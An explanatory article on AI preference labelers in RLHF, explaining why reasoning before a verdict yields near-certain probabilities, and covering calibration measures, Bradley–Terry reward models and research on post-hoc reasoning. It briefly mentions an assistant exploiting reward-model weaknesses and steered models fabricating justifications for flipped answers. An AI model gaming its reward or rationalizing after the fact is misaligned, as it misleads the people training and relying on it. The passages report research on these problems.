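# Why AI preference labelers that reason first give near-certain probabilities, and what this does to reward models

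## How does an AI labeler's verdict become a training target?

An AI preference labeler is a language model that compares two responses to the same prompt and gives the probability that one of them is better. Developers of chat assistants use these probabilities as training data, instead of or alongside human judgments. The method descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then collect comparisons between pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. RLHF relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier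 to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, puts one at a dollar or more, against less than a cent for a verdict from a language model. The best-known early use of AI verdicts came from the company Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgments of harmlessness with a model's judgments under a short list of written principles. (They call the labeler the feedback model and the reward model the preference model.)

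### One comparison, from prompt to label

In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Response A carefully explains the risks of stopping and of continuing. Response B declines to answer and refers the user to a doctor.

The medicine pair is a contested comparison, meaning one on which informed people could disagree or different principles could favor different responses. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle favors the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless", which seems to be A. Under others, the only criterion is which response is less harmful, and a cautious reader might then pick B, since a response with no medical content cannot contain a medical mistake. Anthropic's instructions to human raters differed in a similar way. In earlier work, the company asked crowdworkers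 to choose the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues think this produced a good deal of data in favor of evasive answers. For their own evaluations, they told raters to prefer the more thoughtful and open response whenever two were equally harmless.

Constitutional AI put each comparison to the labeler as a multiple-choice question, in one of two formats.

| | Direct format | Step-by-step format |
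|---|---|---|
| Labeler | A pretrained language model | A model that RLHF had already made helpful |
| Contents of the prompt | The conversation, one principle, responses (A) and (B) | The same, reworded as a request to an assistant |
| Examples placed in front | Sample questions with answers | Handwritten questions with reasoning and answers |
| Words that lead into the reply | "The answer is:" | "Let's think step-by-step:" |
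| Text before the choice | None | A chain of thought |

In the direct format the labeler does not need to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the researchers read off the log-probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and rescale them until the two probabilities sum to 1. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two log-probabilities, the label for A is

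$$q = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A} + e^{\ell_B}}.$$

Suppose in the medicine case the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.54 and "(B)" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other continuations. Then $q = 0.54/0.90 = 0.60$. This value is a soft label, a training target that is a probability. A hard label would record only which response won, as 1 or 0.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used nearly the same procedure at Google, with the options "1" and "2". Labelers, especially small ones, tend to favor a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

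In the step-by-step format, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and the researchers take the probabilities of the two options only after that reasoning. In the handwritten examples, the chain comments on each response and then concludes with a sentence such as "Therefore, option (B) is the best response." After a sentence like that, the probability is usually close to 0 or 1. In the invented case, 60 chains out of 100 favor A and end with a probability of 0.99 for A, while the other 40 favor B and end with 0.01 for A. The mean of these single-chain probabilities, the averaged probability, is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, almost exactly the 0.60 of the direct format. This match comes from the choice of numbers and isn't guaranteed in a real labeler. A developer who samples only one chain per comparison gets either 0.99 or 0.01 instead of the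 average.

Developers accept this because reasoning tends to make the verdicts more accurate. Bai and colleagues found that chains of thought significantly improved larger models' accuracy on 438 test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning consistently brought the labels closer to human preferences. Lambert associates reading off the probability of a letter with earlier models, and says labelers now more commonly explain their reasoning before choosing.

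### From labels to scores

Each label has little effect by itself because a reward model is fitted to many of them. Constitutional AI fitted one reward model to 182,831 AI-labeled comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human-labeled comparisons on helpfulness. A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer produces a single number instead of a next word. This number, $r(x, y)$, is the model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

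Scores and labels are different kinds of quantity, and the Bradley–Terry model connects them. It assumes that every item in a contest has a positive strength, and that an item wins with a probability equal to its share of the combined strength of the two contestants. If the strength of a response is $e^{r}$, then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

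Here $A \succ B$ means that the judge prefers A to B, $\Delta$ is the score gap, and $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the gap, so the data can determine only differences between scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

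Training then adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison with label $q$ is

$$L(\Delta) = -\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

The first term penalizes a low predicted probability for A, in proportion to the label's weight on A. The second does the same for B. With a hard label, one term vanishes, leaving the usual RLHF loss, $-\log\sigma$ of the winner's lead. With a soft label, the two terms push $\Delta$ in opposite directions. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, so the loss is lowest where the prediction equals the label, at $\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

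For the medicine pair with $q = 0.60$, that gap is 0.405. The loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 at a gap of zero and 0.927 at a gap of 2, so overshooting this far raises the loss much more than expressing no preference does. The loss never reaches zero, because the label contains uncertainty that no prediction can remove. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains this using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss equals the divergence between label and prediction plus a constant that depends only on the label, so minimizing one minimizes the other. In the example the constant is 0.673.

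The loss is also linear in $q$, so a hundred copies of the pair, 60 with the target 1 and 40 with the target 0, pull the score gap to the same 0.405 as a hundred copies labeled 0.60. Hard labels are harmless in this respect if each pair has many of them, but Constitutional AI generated only one comparison per prompt.

Soft targets were in use before AI labelers. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and stored each judgment as a distribution over the two clips, with all the weight on the preferred clip or an even split if the person called them equally good. A person's judgment could therefore give a clip a weight of only 0, 0.5 or 1, while an AI labeler's log-probabilities can give it any weight in between.

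In the last stage the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the assistant's responses, $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between them. The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Liu and colleagues explain that without it the assistant may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. At this stage nothing remains of the labeler's principle, its chain or its probability except their effect on the scores.

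### Measuring whether the probabilities are any good

Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones when they used the direct format. They give no figures for this, but suspect the soft labels worked better because they were fairly well calibrated. A labeler is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives at 0.8 should be right.

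The most common measure is the expected calibration error. As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets it out, one sorts $n$ verdicts into $M$ bins by their confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence. Suppose a labeler gives 100 verdicts, 50 at a confidence of 0.6 and 50 at 0.9. Of the first group 30 are right, which is 60 percent and exactly as stated. Of the second group 35 are right, 70 percent where the labeler stated 90. The error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10.

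The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - z_i)^2.$$

In the same example, a verdict given with probability 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The first group averages 0.24, the second 0.25, and the whole set 0.245. If the labeler had given the same verdicts but stated 0.7 for the second group, the average for the whole set would fall to 0.225.

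*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) explains that each measure has a weakness. The expected calibration error can change with the choice of bins, particularly in small samples. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so a low score does not show which of the two is good. A labeler that chooses at random and always states 0.5 will also have a calibration error close to zero, because it is right about half the time, even though its labels are worthless. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which tests panels of language-model judges, therefore relies mainly on the Brier score and the average log loss, which has the same form as the cross-entropy above. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

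### Two meanings of 0.60

All of this assumes that a verdict can be right or wrong. For the medicine pair, it is not obvious what would count as a right verdict, and a label of 0.60 can mean two different things.

A label of 0.60 can express uncertainty about a question that has an answer, such as which of two responses gives the right result for a long calculation. Anyone who did the calculation would know which is better, so further reasoning ought to move the label toward 0 or 1. The same label can also mean that 60 percent of people prefer A and 40 percent prefer B. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target in this second way, as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator from some population prefers a given response. By that definition, a good judge should distinguish an even split from an 80/20 preference and from a case that is objectively certain.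 *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) likewise argues that disagreement among annotators often reflects real differences in perception, and that models should train on the whole distribution of answers.

Each meaning needs its own test. Testing the first requires an answer key, and the evidence for Constitutional AI's soft labels comes from tests of this kind. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that large models give well-calibrated probabilities on lettered multiple-choice questions when the questions are suitably formatted. Bai and colleagues then found that their direct labels were reasonably well calibrated on test comparisons that had a designated better response. Neither result shows that a label of 0.60 matches a 60/40 split among people.

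The second meaning needs many votes on the same pair, and these are scarce. Li and colleagues used ten per pair, but the votes came from a language model playing different personas. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) provides some human evidence. A judge model estimated which of two answers a described student would prefer, and the researchers judged the same comparisons themselves. They agreed with each other on 55 percent of the comparisons where the judge was least confident and on 82 percent where it was most confident. The judge's probabilities implied agreement rates of 52 and 82 percent. (Two people who each independently pick the favorite with probability 0.6 will agree 0.36 + 0.16 = 52 percent of the time.) So the two meanings can coincide in practice, at least for this judge and these few raters, who were guessing at someone else's taste.

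With cross-entropy loss, a label of 0.60 trains the reward model toward a score gap of 0.405, whether the label expresses uncertainty about the right answer or a 60–40 split in people's preferences. If the question has a right answer and the chain of thought has found it, 0.99 may be an improvement on 0.60. But if people divide 60 to 40, reasoning can't make 0.99 correct. Its expected Brier score against a randomly chosen person's preference is 0.39, worse than the 0.24 that 0.60 would score.

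## Why does reasoning first push the probability to nearly 0 or 1?

A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it. In the direct format, that text contains no verdict, so the probability of "(A)" has to reflect how the two responses compare. In the step-by-step format, the text also includes the model's reasoning, which usually names the favored option. After a sentence such as "Therefore, option (A) is the best response," the probability of "(A)" mostly reflects how likely the model is to repeat that verdict. Text rarely contradicts itself from one sentence to the next, so this probability is close to 1.

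The label barely depends on how strong the case for A is. In one chain of reasoning about the medicine pair, the labeler might judge the two responses almost equal and pick A for its extra detail. In another, it might find nothing useful in B. If both chains end with the same sentence, the label will be about 0.99 either way.

Bai and colleagues gave this explanation for their own near-certain labels but did not test it. Xu (2026) came close to testing it directly in *Cherry-pick Override*, a study of language models as fact-checkers. The model gpt-oss-120b read a claim with some evidence, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. Across 279 responses, the first token of the verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and a minimum of 0.99998. In 57 responses, the model chose "supported" or "refuted" for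 a claim that the dataset labeled as conflicting, and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens in any of them. Xu concludes that the written reasoning already settles the verdict and the verdict token only repeats it.

The same experiment shows that such a probability is a poor measure of how stable a verdict is. Xu also had results for the same model, prompts and claims from a different serving system, and the two runs disagreed on 62 of the 279 claims (22 percent). Yet the token probabilities had implied at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of any other verdict. These findings are compatible because the probabilities were conditional on the chain already written, and the model wrote different chains in the other run.

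A chain of reasoning can have this effect even when it is a bad argument. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde et al., 2025) describes a muddled chain about the symptoms of anaphylaxis that gave no real support for its answer. The model was still about 10 percentage points more confident in that answer than when it answered directly. In another of the paper's examples, a coherent chain led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94 percent, compared with over 99 percent after correct reasoning. So the final probability can still reflect some doubt, at least on some questions, but only within a narrow range near 1.

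The commitment can also come well before the concluding sentence. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning chains off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They used problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only chains that had raised the model's confidence substantially. With the model gpt-oss-20b, confidence tended to jump in a single sentence, and the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The models often went on to hedge and recheck their work, with almost no effect on the answer. Corrupting 20 percent of the numbers up to the decisive sentence left the answer unchanged in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when the same corruption was applied after it. If preference labelers behave in the same way, a caveat near the end of a chain will barely change the label.

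### One chain and many chains

Before the labeler writes anything, it is still open which chain it will produce. Let $w(c)$ be the probability that it writes chain $c$ for a given comparison, and let $p_c$ be the single-chain probability of A after that chain. The probability of writing $c$ and then choosing A is $w(c)\,p_c$. Adding this up over all possible chains gives the total probability that the labeler ends up choosing A:

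$$\bar p = \sum_c w(c)\, p_c = \mathbb{E}[p_c].$$

The averaged probability (0.598 in the medicine example) is therefore the expected value of the single-chain probability.

The labeler's uncertainty is still there, but most of it has moved from the last token to the chain. The variance of the final verdict (counting A as 1 and B as 0) splits into two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_c) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_c(1-p_c)\bigr].$$

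In the example, the total variance is 0.2404. Of this, 0.2305 (about 96 percent) comes from which chain the labeler happens to write, and 0.0099 (about 4 percent) comes from the choice of the final token. A developer who reads the probability after one chain sees only that 4 percent. The direct format has no chain, so all of the uncertainty is in the final token.

A label from one randomly sampled chain is thus very noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.48 in the example, but it is unbiased because its expected value is the probability averaged over chains. Opposing hard labels average out over many copies of one pair, and they can also average out across similar pairs. Suppose the training data include many pairs like the medicine pair, each about a different drug and labeled with a single chain. If the reward model treats them all alike, the score gap settles near 0.397, against 0.405 with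 direct labels, so the model can learn a mild preference even when every label is 0.99 or 0.01.

It takes many labels, though. The average of 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.05, and reducing the error to 0.01 would take roughly 2,300 labels.

The argument also depends on sampling the chains at random. Under greedy decoding, the labeler always picks the likeliest next token, so it writes the same chain each time it is given the same comparison. If that chain favors A, the 40 percent of chains that would have favored B never appear. Different drugs and wordings would still produce some variety across similar pairs, but the resulting proportions would not necessarily match the averaged probability. If all the labels came out at 0.99, the reward model would learn a gap of 4.6. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that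 reasoning narrows judges' distributions, but it used greedy decoding for the chains, so its figures leave out the variation between them.

Pooling can also fail inside the reward model, because a large one may memorize the labels of individual pairs, fitting 0.99 for one drug and 0.01 for the next. When each pair has only one label, as in Constitutional AI, the data contains no other label for the same pair to counteract this.

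Sometimes the reasoning chains almost all agree, so averaging them still gives a probability near 0 or 1. If 97 chains in 100 favor A, the averaged probability is 0.96, and sampling more chains only makes that estimate more precise, even though people may split 60 to 40 on the same pair.

### The chain or the new labeler?

When Bai and colleagues added reasoning, they also replaced the pretrained labeler with an RLHF-trained one, which typically wrote better chains of thought, and reworded the question as a conversation. Any of these changes could have made the probabilities more extreme, so comparing the two kinds of label cannot by itself show that the reasoning was responsible.

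*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* had already given reason to suspect RLHF. In a quick experiment, a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless gave probabilities that looked badly miscalibrated. The paper suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. This adjustment divides the log-probabilities by 2.5 before rescaling them, which flattens the distribution.

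That number roughly indicates how much the change of labeler could explain. With two options, temperature divides the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If RLHF sharpened a direct label of 0.60 by the same factor of 2.5, the label would become 0.73. Reaching 0.99 would take a factor of about 11. RLHF could certainly sharpen another labeler by more than 2.5, but on this estimate it would not bring the label for a contested comparison close to 0 or 1 unless the chain of thought also contributed.

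An instruction-tuned labeler can be overconfident even before it reasons. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and it often includes RLHF. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without reasoning. Averaged over the six, the expected calibration error was 0.06 for the pretrained models, 0.19 after tuning, and 0.22 when the tuned models also used their usual chat format.

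They also found that tuned models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own. The researchers showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked whether the answer was correct. The probability of "true" averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. A labeler's chain also sits in the assistant's turn, which may add to its influence on the final choice, although the experiment only tested answers without chains.

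Fu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning while keeping the model fixed. They gave seven models a general-knowledge test twice, once asking for the answer directly and once asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, confidence rose in all seven, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Some of this rise could have come from reasoning changing the answers, so the researchers also looked only at questions where a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy on those questions is the same in both conditions, so only confidence can differ. The calibration error still went up in every model, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. This is good evidence that reasoning can inflate confidence by itself, though the amount varies a great deal between models.

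### Why calibration should depend on foresight

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why both tuning and reasoning can damage calibration. According to the theory, pretraining rewards calibration. Suppose a model puts 70 percent of its probability on its leading answer to each question in some group, but those answers are right only 60 percent of the time. The model could predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from those answers. A well-trained model should already have made any such correction that is easy to learn.

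But the model writes one token at a time, so to make the correction it has to estimate from the start how likely its text is to end in that answer. This is easy for a question about the capital of France, but usually not for a long calculation, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet. When the estimate is hard to make, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. It also gives no reason to expect calibration from reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the prediction loss that the argument depends on.

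Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that gave the most common answer, so it is a kind of averaged probability. Pretrained models that answered without reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, while tuned models were often overconfident. Among three versions of the same Mistral model, the one trained on preferences was much worse calibrated than both the original and the one trained only on example answers.

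Pretrained models that reasoned before answering math problems were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the reasoning chains reached it. One would guess the opposite from single-chain probabilities, since each chain may end with a near-certain probability even when the chains as a group disagree too much. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones, so reasoning does not always make the averaged probability too extreme.

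There is also evidence that reasoning can improve a model's sense of its own uncertainty. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models trained for long reasoning with their non-reasoning counterparts and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. The researchers attribute this to habits such as exploring alternatives and backtracking. But they measured the confidence that models stated in words or numbers, not the probability of a verdict token. A labeler's reasoning might contain a sensible estimate of doubt that never reaches the label, because the developer takes the label from the probability of the letter that follows.

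### Verdicts that come before the reasoning

How much averaging over chains of reasoning moderates a preference labeler's probability depends largely on whether the chains reach different verdicts. If the verdict is mostly settled before the reasoning begins, nearly every chain will reach the same one, and the averaged probability will be almost as extreme as the probability from a single chain.

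*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small instruction-tuned models. The set-up resembled Constitutional AI's, with two lettered options and the prompt "Let's think step by step". The researchers recorded each model's internal activations just before it began reasoning and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from them. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

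| Task | Probe score before the chain, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

The high scores say something about how often chains disagree. The activations before the chain are the same for every chain that could follow from a given prompt, so a probe can't predict differences among them. If every question in a balanced test split its chains 60 to 40, even the best possible probe would score only 0.60. A score of 0.99 therefore implies that on most questions the chains would nearly all have ended in the same answer. (Cox and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which reduces variety somewhat.)

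They then pushed the activations toward the opposite answer while the model was writing. This often flipped the answer, and the model would then give reasons for the new one, in one case asserting that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Pushing equally hard in random directions had less effect. Even if the model had an answer ready before it wrote the chain, its final answer still depended on the chain's text. When the researchers replaced the chain with one containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions.

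*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for two models trained to reason at length, which had to decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. Probes could already predict the decision before the first word of reasoning, and this early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time. Reasoning may still change the decision in a fair number of cases.

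How early the answer is settled seems to depend on the task. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, often had their answer early in the chain of reasoning on questions that mainly needed recall, but formed it gradually on graduate-level science questions. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, found that the decision usually formed after the halfway point of the chain.

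A probe can pick up something other than a decision, so some of this evidence needs care. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) looked at chains that mention a wrong candidate before reaching the right answer. Just before the wrong candidate appeared, a probe could identify it 97 percent of the time, but a matching probe for the final answer did little better than chance. So a successful probe in the middle of a chain may only be detecting the next word. In a different model and task, though, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. The problem is less serious for probes placed before the chain, where the answer is usually still many words away. The experiments that changed answers by altering activations also give some independent support.

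None of these studies tested a labeler comparing two responses. The closest task is probably judging social acceptability, which also involves judging conduct and needs little calculation. On that task, the verdict was almost fully predictable in advance, and reasoning barely changed accuracy. If a real labeler treated the medicine pair the same way, its chains might split 95 to 5 instead of the invented 60 to 40, and the averaged probability would be 0.94. Random sampling would then do little to bring the label back toward 0.60.

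## How strong is the evidence that reasoning makes judges overconfident?

There is strong evidence that reasoning makes judges more certain, but the evidence that it makes them overconfident varies with the judge and the task. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who gave language-model judges the same comparisons with and without reasoning. Reasoning always narrowed the judges' distributions. For GPT-4o, a strong judge, it usually also moved the probabilities further from human preferences. For a weaker judge choosing between two responses, it moved them closer, because the verdicts improved enough to outweigh the extra certainty.

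### The same judges with and without reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three much smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. In separate tests, each judge scored one response at a time from 1 to 9, scored both responses in a single prompt, and chose the better response without scoring either, as a preference labeler does. In the reasoning condition, they prompted the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict.

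Wang and colleagues used two standard datasets. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, each with a designated better response that people had checked. MT-Bench has 3,355 human votes on 1,814 comparisons, and the votes sometimes conflict. For MT-Bench, they measured accuracy on the 1,132 comparisons with unanimous votes, and squared error against the average vote on all 1,814, including the contested ones.

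The table gives the results for choosing the better response. Spread is the average standard deviation of the judge's distribution, with the options placed at 0 and 1. (A label of 0.60 has a spread of 0.49, and a label of 0.99 has a spread of 0.10.)

| | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, direct | Llama, reasoning | Llama, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, RewardBench | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.215 | 0.318 |
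| Spread, MT-Bench | 0.012 | 0.114 | 0.186 | 0.331 |
| Accuracy, RewardBench | 88.6% | 90.5% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Accuracy, MT-Bench | 87.3% | 85.9% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Squared error, RewardBench | 0.094 | 0.077 | 0.187 | 0.214 |
| Squared error, MT-Bench | 0.136 | 0.101 | 0.126 | 0.135 |

GPT-4o was already quite certain about most RewardBench pairs before it reasoned. Its average spread was 0.065, the same as for a judge that is evenly split on 13 percent of the comparisons and certain about the rest. With reasoning, the equivalent share of even splits falls to 0.4 percent. Llama remained much less certain. Its spread after reasoning was 0.215, the same as for a judge that gives every verdict a probability of 0.95, so not every judge ends up at 0.99 or above.

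A smaller spread is overconfidence only if the verdicts aren't accurate enough to justify the extra certainty. The clearest sign that GPT-4o was overconfident comes from MT-Bench, where reasoning raised its accuracy by 1.4 points but also raised its squared error by about a third. More accurate verdicts should lower the error, so the probabilities had probably become too extreme. However, the two measures cover different sets of comparisons, and some of the increase in error may come from pairs on which people disagreed. On RewardBench, reasoning also raised GPT-4o's error, but part of that increase came from a drop in accuracy.

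Llama, by contrast, did better with reasoning on RewardBench. Its accuracy rose by 5.6 points and its squared error fell, even though its spread shrank by about a third. The other small judges also chose more accurately with reasoning. On RewardBench, Mistral's accuracy rose from 59.1 to 63.9 percent and Prometheus's from 48.8 to 69.7 percent. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two responses requires a more capable judge, so a small model gains more from reasoning than it loses in graded information. When prompted to answer directly, Prometheus was right only 33.4 percent of the time on MT-Bench, well below guessing, which suggests that the direct prompt didn't work for that model.

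When the judges gave scores instead of choosing between responses, reasoning usually made them less accurate. They did better without it in 30 of 40 cases when the researchers compared mean scores. Most of this benefit came from using the whole distribution of scores. When judges scored RewardBench responses one at a time, removing the reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.5 points if the researchers compared mean scores, but by only 1.4 points if they compared the most likely scores. A developer who keeps only the final verdict therefore has much less to gain from dropping the reasoning.

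### Certain in both orders

Reasoning also changed how the order of the two responses affected the judges. Wang and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and measured how far the judge's probability for a given response moved. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average difference was almost the same with reasoning (0.086) as without it (0.087), but the average squared difference was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without it.

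These differences range from 0 to 1, and squaring shrinks every value in between, so if the average difference and the average squared difference nearly match, almost every difference must be close to 0 or 1. With reasoning, GPT-4o therefore reversed its verdict on about 8 percent of the comparisons and was nearly certain both times. Without reasoning, the order had about the same average effect, but more of it came from moderate shifts. Reasoning also made these severe reversals more common for Llama, although the increase on MT-Bench was tiny (0.174 with reasoning, 0.172 without).

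Developers often average the verdicts from the two orders to cancel this bias. If each verdict is nearly certain, the average is always close to 0, 0.5 or 1. A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4o's labels behaved like this. Suppose every verdict was fully certain, 8.3 percent reversed with the order, and the averaged label favored the right response in half of those cases. To match the reported accuracy of 88.6 percent, another 7.25 percent must have been wrong in both orders. The expected squared error is then 0.0725 + 0.083 × 0.25 = 0.093, close to the reported 0.094.

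In the invented medicine example, assume that each order independently produces a reasoning chain favoring A with probability 0.6. The label averaged over the two orders will be 0.99 in 36 percent of cases, 0.50 in 48 percent and 0.01 in 16 percent. Averaging makes the label less extreme on the whole, but it still can't be 0.60. A label of 0.50 could come from either a close comparison or a judge that always prefers whichever response comes first.

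Even probabilities given without reasoning contain little information about whether people disagree. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human votes, Wang and colleagues correlated the spread of the votes with the spread of the judge's distribution. When GPT-4o chose between responses, the rank correlation was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. Llama showed no significant correlation either way. Removing the reasoning would therefore give a developer a somewhat better signal of disagreement from GPT-4o.

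These experiments used one prompt for each setting, short explanations, and a single greedily decoded chain. Wang and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason at length, and they didn't train anything on the resulting labels.

### Why developers ask for reasoning anyway

Developers add reasoning to improve accuracy, but the gains can be small for preference labeling. Lee and colleagues measured how often labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, agreed with human preferences on three tasks. They varied both the instructions and the reasoning, and included worked examples in some prompts.

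| Instructions | Reasoning first? | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | Yes | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | No | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | Yes | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | No | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, two examples | Yes | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Reasoning helped with summaries under every set of instructions. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave a clear gain only with the short instructions, and it lowered agreement on harmlessness when the prompt included examples. Agreement on harmlessness was highest, at 72.1 percent, when the prompt had short instructions, two examples and no reasoning. The harmlessness results are relevant to Constitutional AI because all of its AI labels were about harmlessness.

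Most of these differences are close in size to the sampling noise. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, so a single agreement rate has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, although comparing prompts on the same pairs reduces the noise somewhat. The measure also converts every soft label to a hard one before checking it, so labels of 0.51 and 0.99 for the same response count equally. A prompt could therefore improve on this measure while its probabilities got worse.

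Lee and colleagues also trained summarization assistants on two sets of labels, one from the short direct prompt and the other from the detailed prompt with reasoning. The reward model trained on the reasoned labels was less accurate on held-out human preferences, at 74.2 percent against 77.9. But people preferred the summaries from the assistant trained with that reward model 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after a correction for length. The prompts differed in both their instructions and their use of reasoning, so we can't tell which difference caused either result. The preference for those summaries still gives developers some reason to have labelers reason first, even if the probabilities get worse.

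The evidence that reasoning helps judges is stronger for models trained to think at length. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised the largest (4-billion-parameter) model's average accuracy across the four categories from 79 to 90 percent, using about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation.

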